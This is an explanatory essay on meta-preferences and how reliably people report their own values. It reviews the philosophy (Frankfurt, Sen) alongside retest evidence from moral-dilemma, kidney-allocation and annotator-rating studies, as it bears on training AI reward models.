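# How reliable are people's judgements about their own values, and can AI systems be trained on them?

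## What is a meta-preference, and how does it become training data?

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, which to act on, or which should count when one's preferences conflict. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but wish that cigarettes had no appeal. That wish is a meta-preference, while the desire for the cigarette is a first-order preference, meaning a preference between particular things. Philosophers took up the distinction in the 1970s to think about free will and addiction, and economists used it to argue that people's choices don't always match their values.

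AI developers have a newer reason to care, because they train language models partly on human judgement. They usually ask people which of two responses they prefer, but they can also ask for something more general, such as a written rule for how the model should behave or an account of what a person would ideally want from it. These more general answers are higher-order value judgements, which are judgements about values or preferences rather than verdicts on particular cases. The term includes both meta-preferences and general principles.

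Suppose a patient with a serious diagnosis uses an AI system to ask about her condition. When she sees two answers side by side, she tends to choose the more reassuring one. When the developer asks what she wants from the system in general, she says she wants the plain truth. Asked whether the system should follow that rule on a night when she is frightened, she is unsure.

It is unclear whether her comparisons are more reliable than her rule and her view of when it should apply. The comparisons are concrete, and a rule is easy to state. But the comparisons may reflect moments of weakness, and the rule may be what she thinks with a clear head. If the comparisons are more reliable, how should a system that learns from her treat the rule and her view of when it applies?

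### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the distinction its best-known form in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Lecture notes from Pomona College define the paper's terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. It is a second-order volition if the person wants that first-order desire to be their will. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire that isn't a volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it better, but doesn't want to take the drug.

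The patient's words can be ambiguous in the same way. If she says she wishes she liked blunt answers, she may mean that she would like to be someone who enjoys frankness, or that she wants the system to give her blunt answers even though she dislikes them. The system could carry out only the second wish.

Frankfurt also compares two drug addicts. The unwilling addict has conflicting desires and wants the desire to abstain to win, but it loses. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict but has no preference about which desire wins. Frankfurt counts young children and some adults as wantons. This matters for surveys because a wanton can still tick a box, and the result would be a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. When the patient says she is unsure about frightened nights, she may be reporting that she has no higher-order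 preference about them, and a form that made her choose yes or no would record one anyway.

Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist, recast the idea in terms of rankings in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, retells Jeffrey's example of a heavy smoker. The smoker prefers smoking to abstaining (S ≻ A), but would prefer to have the opposite preference, which is written (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A). These rankings don't contradict each other, because the first ranks acts and the second ranks preferences. Ji takes "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it, and distinguishes this from wanting a certain state of mind. For example, a killer who has decided not to kill may still wish to be rid of the desire to kill.

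Ji's model also suggests why second-order preferences are hard to see from outside. In its basic version, which sets aside any interest in outcomes, the value of choosing an option x from a menu is

V(x, menu) = v(x) − v(reference)

where v scores options by the person's ideal ranking and the reference is some option on the menu against which she measures her choice. As long as the menu stays the same, the reference term is a constant, and her behaviour looks just like that of someone with ordinary tastes. That is one reason to ask people about their values as well as watching what they pick.

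In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objects that standard theory gives each person a single preference ordering and expects it to represent their interests, their welfare, what they think ought to happen and what they actually choose. A person with no use for these distinctions, he wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The blog post *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) explains the underlying contrast between sympathy and commitment. If news of torture makes you ill, your concern for the victims is sympathy. If the news leaves you feeling no worse, but you think torture is wrong and would act to stop it, your concern is commitment, which can lead you to choose something that does nothing for your own welfare.

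To make room for commitment, Sen proposed rankings of preference rankings. Take a set X of possible actions and let Y be the set of all the ways of ordering X. A meta-ranking is an ordering of Y. Sen's illustration uses four members of Y:

- M, the most moral ordering
- C, the ordering that the person's actual choices follow
- A, the ordering by personal welfare, including the pleasures and pains of sympathy
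- B, the ordering by self-interest with sympathy left out

One morality might rank them M, C, A, B, from best to worst. This ranking is more informative than just naming M as the best, because people often fall short of M, and some ways of falling short are worse than others.

A full meta-ranking quickly becomes too long for anyone to complete. Three answers to a question can be ordered in six ways and five answers in 120, so a full meta-ranking for five answers would have to rank all 120 orders. Sen allowed for partial meta-rankings, and in practice people offer fragments, such as "I wish I liked vegetarian food more". He also accepted that observed choices alone could not provide the evidence for commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes his call for other sources, "including introspection and discussion". A developer who asks people for their principles relies on much the same sources.

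This does not mean that the higher-order judgement should take priority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. The Pomona College notes include a challenge to students to think of someone who would be freer acting on first-order desires than on second-order ones. Someone whose upbringing made them ashamed of a harmless pleasure seems to be an example.

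The notes also raise the question of why anyone should stop at the second order, and the forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* has a good example of a third-order preference. Many people want their choice between two options not to depend on what else is available. It would be odd to choose apple pie over blueberry, then switch to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Yet a guest who does not want to seem greedy takes the second-largest piece of cake, and which piece that is depends on the others. The guest has broken a meta-preference but is content with this on reflection, and that contentment is a meta-meta-preference. A choice that conflicts with a person's rule is therefore not always a mistake, since the rule may have needed an exception.

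### Four kinds of higher-order judgement

"Judgements about values" is a loose label, and it covers at least four different tasks.

| Kind of judgement | How the patient might put it | What she has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to want something | "I wish comfort mattered less to me." | What she would be like with different tastes, and whether she would welcome the change |
| Endorsing a principle | "Tell me the truth even if it upsets me." | What the rule would mean in cases she has not yet met |
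| Stating a weight | "Honesty matters twice as much to me as comfort." | How strongly each consideration moves her, or ought to |
| Judging a procedure | "Go by what I decided when I was calm." | Which state of mind, or which person, to trust when judgements clash |

The boundaries between types of meta-preference are not sharp. *Learning (meta-)preferences* divides meta-preferences differently, into those about "unendorsed factors", such as a prejudice or a worry that sways people against their wishes, and those about "decision desiderata", properties that people want their decisions to have, such as consistency over time. According to the post, the two overlap, since inconsistency over time is also an influence that a person may not endorse.

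Still, the four tasks draw on different abilities, so evidence about one may not apply to the others. A person might hold firmly to honesty for decades without being able to give it a sensible numerical weight or knowing who should decide on exceptions. If an experiment found that people misreport the weights behind their choices, that would cast doubt on training methods that rely on stated weights, but much less on a survey in which people describe the answers they would ideally want.

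Stated weights are also ambiguous. When the patient says that honesty matters twice as much to her as comfort, she may be describing how she chooses or stating an ideal of how she ought to choose. She may hold that ideal precisely because she fails to live up to it, so a record of her choices could disprove only the description.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Learning from human feedback means training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Typically, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture, that developers use comparisons because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some forms also let people rate how much better it is on a five- or eight-point scale, but almost every developer reduces the result to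 one chosen and one rejected answer.

A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts these choices into scores. Give each answer a number r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises this to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probability.

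The scores come from the reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. The developer adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made, and then trains the original system to write answers that score well.

If the patient picks the reassuring answer in eight comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points in favour of reassurance. Because reassurance always scores higher, a system trained to maximise this score will drift towards reassuring her every time, rather than eight times in ten, unless something restrains the training. Her two votes for bluntness only narrow the gap. The gap would be the same if she had picked reassurance on eight bad nights and bluntness on two calm days, provided nothing in the prompts distinguished the nights from the days.

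The formula belongs to a wider family of assumptions about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, they pick the best option more reliably. With two options and β set to one, this becomes the Bradley–Terry formula, with the scores as the utilities. The formula therefore assumes that a person has a fixed set of scores and reports them with some noise.

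Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a poor description of people. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person puts it together as the question comes up, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Lambert is also sceptical. The classical theorem that justifies a single utility score holds only for preferences that meet certain conditions, such as not being circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). He argues that essentially none of those conditions hold here, because preferences drift during labelling, shift with the framing and reduce many qualities to one number. If this is right, comparisons have no automatic advantage over principles. The patient may be making up her choice between two answers on the spot, just as she may be making up her rule.

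A set of comparisons may already contain the developer's principles, as the labellers interpret them. Before work begins, developers agree detailed written instructions with the companies that supply the labellers. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow requests, OpenAI wrote pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert treats it as an open question whether labellers follow such instructions or their own values, and points out that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects the instructions, because commercial developers keep the process closed.

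### How judgements about values enter training

Developers and researchers also use higher-order judgements more directly, by several routes.

One way is to write principles down and have a model apply them. The developer supplies a rule such as "prefer the more honest answer", a language model uses it to compare pairs of answers, and its choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model. The patient's rule could be used in training this way without her rating any answers.

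A rubric breaks the goal into items and gives each one points. A human or a model checks an answer against the items, and the total is the reward. The points are stated weights, whether or not their author thinks of them that way, and they can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose a rubric for the patient gives three points for a clear prognosis and one for a warm tone. A clear but cold answer then beats a warm but vague one by three points to one, and the result would be reversed if the points were swapped.

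A person's ideal preference is what she says she would want if she wanted what she thinks she should. Surveys of ideal preferences use the same format as ordinary comparisons but ask a different question. The patient would see the same two answers and say which one she would choose if she were the person she hopes to be. Because she is still choosing between two answers, the same formula can turn her choices into scores. A developer could then train one reward model on her ordinary choices and another on her ideal ones.

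Elicited statements of value start with the reasons behind a choice. A human or chatbot interviewer asks a person what matters to them in a given situation, and the developer turns the replies into guidance for the model. The patient might explain that she needs the truth because she has decisions to make about work and family. Her reason suggests which truths she needs and how soon, information that neither her comparisons nor her rule contains.

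The last route is process-level feedback, in which people judge how the system learns from or interprets their feedback, rather than judging its answers. The patient might tell the system to discount any rating she gave late at night. Her uncertainty about the nights when she is frightened concerns this kind of instruction.

*Learning (meta-)preferences* outlines a learner that would give such judgements great authority. It would start from the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals and correct them for bias, counting something as a bias only if the person would endorse calling it one. Higher-order preferences would override lower-order ones. The post describes this rule as a simplification, used because it lacks a good way to weigh the levels against each other. For example, a desire to stop procrastinating is worth following, but perhaps not if it stifles the imagination.

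The post also warns that asking people directly what they endorse is risky, because a system that chooses the questions can influence the answers. It suggests inferring preferences from data the system could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. That would guard against manipulation, but if the patient fell ill only last month, her behaviour over the past year would contain almost no evidence of how she wants to hear bad news.

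## What would it mean for a judgement about values to be reliable?

A judgement is reliable to the degree that it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose a patient says on Monday that she wants the plain truth, and on Thursday that she would rather have comfort. If she received bad scan results on Wednesday, she may have changed her mind for a good reason. If nothing happened in between, neither answer is a good guide to what she wants.

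Researchers can check a judgement in at least five ways, and each of them works for a rule as well as for a choice between two answers:

- Retest: she gives the same answer when she meets the same question again.
- Equivalent wording or order: she gives the same answer when the question has different words but the same meaning, or when the options change places.
- Consistency within a level: her comparisons do not contradict one another, and neither do her principles.
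- Coherence between levels: her principles and stated weights agree with her verdicts on particular cases.
- Prediction: her answer matches what she later does.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, set three conditions for a clean retest: nothing relevant changes between the first and second time people are asked, people don't remember the first time, and those who drop out are no more or less stable than those who stay. These conditions are hard to meet together, because a long gap helps people forget but also gives them time to learn something new or leave the study. Jenke and King therefore asked the same question twice in one survey, with similar questions in between. On average across 53 surveys, 23% of people changed their answer to a two-option question, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by coin flip.

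Changing the order of questions can mislead for a different reason. *Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* reports two survey experiments in which order affected people's answers because their preference on one issue depended on how another issue turned out. The patient might want blunt answers only if she can see a doctor the same day. If the form mentions appointments first, she answers the question about bluntness with the doctor in mind, so she fails the order test even though there is nothing wrong with her preference.

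A judgement can pass one test and fail another. Every month for a year, the patient might say she wants the plain truth, then pick the reassuring answer from a pair. Her rule and her comparisons both pass the retest, but they don't cohere. Something similar happens with political opinions. Lauderdale separates the part of people's opinions that their other views would predict from a part that is idiosyncratic but stable. Someone with idiosyncratic views might look muddled to a researcher who expects the usual combinations, yet give the same answers year after year.

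Coherence between levels can fail badly even on simple problems. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic describes a choice between two road-safety programmes. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Each answer implied a trade-off between money and lives, and according to those trade-offs only 4% of them would choose the programme that saved more lives. If the groups were alike, at least 63% of people would have contradicted themselves had they done both tasks.

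The tests also depend on one another. The political scientist Philip Converse pointed out in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that an unstable belief can't be closely tied to any other belief, even a perfectly stable one. In measurement theory, the correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the retest correlation is 0.8 for a principle and 0.5 for a case judgement, the ceiling is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.5 between them might conclude that people ignore their principles, when most of the shortfall from 1 is due to noise.

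A person's everyday choices can't disprove an ideal she holds, so the prediction test needs a later act that expresses that ideal, such as leaving a "blunt answers" setting on after a bad week.

### Consistent answers to a different question

Validity is the degree to which a judgement measures what researchers take it to measure. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotators' answers reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may read as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive" and another as "actionable". An annotator who always reads it as "informative" will give much the same ratings next month. But if the developer wants to know which answers support frightened patients, those ratings measure something else, and more retests will not reveal the problem.

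To tell whether annotators disagree about values or only about what a word means, researchers have to study how people interpret the question. They can ask annotators what they took the word to mean, or check whether groups who otherwise answer alike differ on one item (psychologists call this differential item functioning). A developer might train the system to treat two annotators differently if they value different things, but should rewrite the question if they only read a word differently.

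A biased question can also produce stable answers. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. This might shift many answers, but by about the same amount in the test and the retest, so the answers would look just as stable. When they compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions, none of the improvements changed stability significantly.

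Someone may endorse "be honest" for decades partly because the phrase leaves so much open. This matters for principles because they consist mostly of words like "honest" and "helpful". Similarly, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) expect abstract questions in political surveys to be less valid than realistic choices between candidates, even where the abstract questions get steadier answers.

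### Having no opinion, and making one up on the spot

Converse's paper is the classic source for the idea of a non-attitude. He used interviews that put the same policy questions to the same American voters about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

In a third round of interviews, people's answers from four years earlier predicted their current ones just as well as their answers from two years earlier did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. Converse proposed a "black and white" model in which some people hold a perfectly stable opinion and everyone else answers at random. On that model, 13 in 20 means that about 30% of people had an opinion, because 30% plus half of the remaining 70% makes 65%. The model fitted almost perfectly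 for a question about government and private enterprise, and somewhat less well for the others.

Converse concluded that people without an opinion on an issue "should be set aside". He also argued that the questions were not simply bad, because people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions.

Still, his data could also be explained if everyone held a fixed opinion and reported it with some random error, because old answers would then predict current ones just as well as recent answers do. Jenke and King favour an account of this sort, in which some randomness is part of how people decide. In one of their experiments, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better one for them, and asked them to vote for four offices. Choosing A every time was the best bet, but 45% didn't, even though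 the researchers had just given them a basis for choosing. So a changed answer doesn't prove that someone has no opinion, though the experiment can't show that people have opinions about any particular question of policy or honesty.

In one study in Slovic's paper on constructed preferences, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets and later named a selling price for each. The first bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the first bet put a higher price on the second.

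Random answers would not lean so heavily in one direction. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, whereas choosing draws attention to the odds. In later experiments, replacing cash prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners cut these reversals from 41% to 24%. When researchers added a fixed sum of money as a third option, they found that 90% of the reversals arose because pricing and choosing gave different results. Only 10% involved circular preferences, in which the choices themselves contradict one another.

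Non-attitudes and constructed preferences therefore need different treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, since they contain no information about values. Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, did not find that questions were more reliable when people could answer "don't know", which is an obvious alternative to excluding or downweighting answers afterwards.

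Discarding constructed preferences would waste information, because they reflect considerations that matter to the person. Asking the same question more often won't help much, since each repetition draws attention to the same considerations. It makes more sense to vary the wording and the method, or to help people work through the trade-offs. Slovic quotes a proposal that survey designers should act "not as archaeologists" but as architects, who help people build a value they can defend. For the patient, that might mean discussing which decisions depend on her prognosis before asking for her rule. The drawback is that the designer then has some influence over her rule.

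In practice, researchers often struggle to tell the two apart. Ghafouri and colleagues rely partly on content. Wildly different ratings of a routine greeting suggest a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have a view about. But a neutral reply to a controversial question could reasonably strike the same person as balanced one day and evasive the next.

### Why the published figures are hard to compare

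Researchers usually measure a value by asking several questions and averaging the answers, but they often record a case judgement as a single choice. This gives values a large advantage. When a researcher adds up k answers, the part that reflects the person's real position accumulates, while random errors partly cancel. If each answer has reliability r, the reliability of the total is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

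r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If six questions each have a retest correlation of 0.5, their total score has a retest correlation of 3 / 3.5, or about 0.86. If a study finds 0.86 for a six-question honesty scale and 0.6 for a single choice between two answers, the scale looks far more reliable. But a single choice is more reliable than a single question from the scale, at 0.6 against 0.5, and six such choices together would reach 0.9. This calculation holds only if the questions measure the same thing equally well and have independent errors. Averaging doesn't remove an error that repeats across questions, such as misreading "helpful" in all six.

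In the dispute over Converse, *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) also averaged answers to many survey questions on the same broad area, such as moral issues. It found that voters' preferences were much more stable and structured than single questions suggested. This is good evidence that people have general leanings, but it doesn't make any single answer more trustworthy, which matters if a developer collects only one.

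Rates of changed answers raise a separate problem, because researchers define them differently. Suppose the patient departs from her usual answer a share d of the time. Two of her answers differ when exactly one of them is a departure, which happens

2d(1 − d)

of the time. If she departs 20% of the time, 32% of pairs will differ. Both numbers describe the same behaviour, but the second sounds much worse.

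*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports that people deciding who should get a kidney departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time in controversial cases. These rates can't be compared directly with the 23% in Jenke and King's surveys, which counts pairs of answers that differ. If everyone is equally changeable, 23% corresponds to a departure rate of about 13%, which is within the range for kidneys. But the same 23% would appear if 46% of people answered by coin flip and the rest always gave the same answer, so a single retest can't distinguish a population of slightly noisy people from one in which many have no real attitude on the question.

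Finally, some agreement happens by chance. The usual correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends partly on the number of options. In one of Jenke and King's experiments, 53% of people changed their answer to a seven-point question about environmental regulation, against about 26% for a choice between two options. If people used all the options equally, chance agreement would be 14% for the first and 50% for the second. The corrected scores are then 0.38 and 0.48, a much smaller gap.

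Retest agreement also depends on how popular an answer is, which matters a great deal for principles. If 90% of people endorse "tell me the truth", two strangers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). After correcting for this chance agreement, a retest agreement of 90% scores 0.44. If a comparison splits people evenly, 75% agreement is enough to score 0.5. The correction can be too harsh, since nearly everyone may sincerely hold the principle, so it is best to report both the raw agreement and the corrected score.

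### What a fair test would need

Clayton and colleagues came close to a fair test of whether general judgements are less reliable than specific ones. They asked the same people to choose between political candidates and to answer general questions about the same subjects, such as the size of government, then repeated both about a week later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time when choosing between candidates, and between 86.7% and 97.4% of the time on the general questions. If general judgements were less reliable, we would expect people to be less consistent on the general questions than on the candidate choices.

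But the candidates differed in several ways at once, while each general question covered a single subject. Jenke and King found that people changed their answers more often on questions that took longer to answer, and almost never changed their answers to a question about gender. The candidates may have been harder to judge because they were complicated, not because they were particular cases. The general questions were also about politics rather than people's own preferences, so they provide little evidence about meta-preferences.

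A fair test would keep at least five things the same at both levels:

| What to match | What could go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| People | More careful people might answer the questions about principles. |
| Topic | People might have firmer views on one subject than on another. |
| Response format | More options leave more room for answers to differ. |
| Number of items | Averaging would favour the level with more questions. |
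| Interval | People would have more time to forget, or to change their minds, at one level. |

For the patient's topic, researchers could show one group of people six pairs of medical answers and six pairs of rules, such as "tell me the truth even if it upsets me" against "let me decide how much to hear". The two options in each question would have equally clear labels, since Alwin and Krosnick found that fuller labels went with higher reliability. A week later, the same people would answer all twelve questions again. The researchers would report single-question and six-question results for both the answers and the rules, with and without the correction for chance.

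They would also need to choose pairs of similar difficulty, perhaps by using a pilot study to find pairs that divide people about equally and take about the same time to answer. Someone who repeats their earlier answer from memory will look more reliable than they are. None of the 9,472 people in Clayton and colleagues' surveys reported noticing a repeated question, but those questions were complicated tables of features, and a short rule is probably much easier to remember. The researchers could hide the rules among similar ones and ask people afterwards which they recognised.

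## Do people give the same answer when asked twice?

People usually give the same answer. In studies that repeat difficult moral questions, they typically depart from their earlier or usual answer about 10–20% of the time, while their answers to easy questions hardly change. Their views on general moral statements seem about as stable as their verdicts on particular cases. However, these studies tested different people over different intervals, and none repeated questions about which of a person's own preferences should count.

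### Choosing who gets a kidney

Some of the most detailed retest evidence on judgements about specific cases comes from two small online studies by Boerstler and colleagues, which asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The studies ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

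In the second study, the patients differed in years of life gained, number of elderly dependents, time spent waiting, capacity to work afterwards and level of obesity. The 52 participants departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs and 12–14% of the time on the three controversial ones. The first study had 19 participants and simpler patients, and only one of its repeated pairs really divided people. Participants departed from their usual answer on that pair about 10% of the time. The rates for individual controversial pairs therefore run from about 10% to 14%, a narrower range than the 10–18% in the paper's summary.

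People varied widely around these averages. On the controversial pairs, some participants gave the same answer every time and others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six repeated pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (for one of the pairs, an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1). They could also go back and correct a slip before confirming a choice, and they did so less than 2% of the time.

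A better predictor was how close the choice was for the person making it. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature and used those weights to score the patients. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. This result is somewhat circular, because the answers to the repeated pairs helped determine the weights.

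A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), removed that overlap by estimating the weights only from pairs that weren't repeated. It still found that people were less stable on closer choices. The study had up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and described each patient by eight features. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. The six repeated pairs ranged from the easiest, where one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, to the hardest, where four features favoured each patient.

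On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 34% of the time. This chance rate is below 50% because the "usual" answer is whichever one came up more often among the six answers given to each repeated pair over three sessions. A rate of 20% is more than halfway from perfect consistency to chance.

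### Changes in how people decide

A person can answer six repeated pairs consistently while gradually changing how they decide in general. To test for this, both studies fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then measured how often each person's models predicted the same choices for new pairs.

In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, two models of the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 78% for models of different people. The researchers also simulated a participant who always followed a fixed rule, and models of that participant agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 choices aren't enough to determine exactly how someone decides. So about 11 of the 17 points by which models of the same person fell short of full agreement could arise even if people were perfectly consistent.

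Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between a person's models declined slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). They then divided participants into four groups using median splits on the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models.

| Group | People | Repeated answers | Fitted model | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
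| C1 | 147 | More stable | More stable | They relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. |
| C2 | 49 | More stable | Less stable | They did the same, but started with a more complicated way of deciding. |
| C3 | 55 | Less stable | More stable | They kept using many features, with little change. |
| C4 | 153 | Less stable | Less stable | They used many features and kept changing how much each one counted. |

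The simplification in C1 and C2 has two plausible explanations. Participants may have got tired and started looking at only one or two features, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but the choices would look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

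C4 is also ambiguous. Its members answered faster than those in C3, which suggests less deliberation, but they may also have been considering each pair of patients on its merits. The size of their shifts is hard to judge because the measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only rise, and it includes any error from fitting a model to 60 choices.

People whose answers were less stable were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate Bradley–Terry model on each participant's choices, using a small neural network to produce the scores. These models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for C4 than for C1. They also trained a single language model, GPT-2, on half of everyone's choices pooled together. This reduced the gap between the two groups to 5 points, but the pooled model made more errors than the individual models in all four groups, including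 the stable ones, so the smaller gap is not a reason to prefer pooling.

Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, a model that knows all their usual answers will still be wrong about 20% of the time. But for C4 the error also grew as the models got older. The growth was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. Random wavering would make a model just as inaccurate at the start as later, so the growing error suggests that some of these people were deciding differently by the end. If so, a developer would do better to collect fresh answers from them than to keep refining a model of their old ones.

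### Ratings of AI systems

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets that are closer to an annotator's ordinary work than kidney allocation is. In PRISM, people rated language models' replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets used scales of about 100 points.

The PRISM and PluriHarms datasets were not designed for retesting, so the researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms.

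These figures are weak estimates of how often people contradict themselves. The PluriHarms pairs came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of the four, for example, one prompt asked about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other asked about teenagers. A person who rated the two differently may have been responding to that difference. In roughly 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the person gave the higher harm rating to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

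The PRISM figure of about 20% could be far too low. A robustness check in the same paper applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs and finds 54.9% of them inconsistent. The average gap between paired ratings, 23.7 points, also fits the higher rate better. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15 points, the remaining fifth would have to differ by almost 60 points on average.

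The three PluriHarms pairs that asked for the same thing in different words are a better test, although they also test the effect of wording. On these, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at the maximum of 100, then rated a reworded version at 0. Some of the variation may be reasonable. The first wording scored 15 points higher on average across all annotators, so many people seem to have found it more alarming.

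Ghafouri and colleagues also looked closely at 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated exactly the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They sorted these by what might have gone wrong:

- 25 were non-attitudes. One annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.
- 14 were constructed preferences. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54.
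- 4 looked like confusion about the task, such as a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- 1 seemed to be a real but unsettled view, about whether an AI system should agree with a political statement.

All 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so we can't use them to estimate how often exact repeats get different ratings. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of the content, so it isn't surprising that they classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes. The annotator may have had some other reason for the three scores, since the researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but the rest of the conversation could have been different.

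Ghafouri and colleagues measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much their harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers then simulated five-person panels that decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. Removing the less consistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

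A shared lean towards leniency would be a more serious problem for a reward model than random noise, because it wouldn't average out. But varied ratings within a theme don't necessarily mean that someone changed their answer. Some prompts about privacy are harmless and others are dangerous, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. Some of the people who looked inconsistent may have been drawing finer distinctions.

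The filter was also severe, since it discarded the less consistent half of the annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues counted 17 prompts whose verdicts changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The simulation is good evidence that a small panel's verdicts depend on who is on it, but it doesn't show which verdicts were right, and the paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Screening annotators in advance would be difficult in any case, because their demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

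### Dilemmas and general moral statements

For decades, psychologists have asked people about their general moral beliefs more than once, mostly to check the questionnaires. In one of the best known, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." These statements are principles because they apply to many cases. The questions cover five areas: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

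In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of another, and repeated them about a week later with the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of answers moved from one side of the seven-point scale to the other. The rate was 8% for a dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, and 20% for one about a person who could divert poisonous gas from five workers towards one. A further 11% of answers moved onto or off the midpoint, labelled "Neither".

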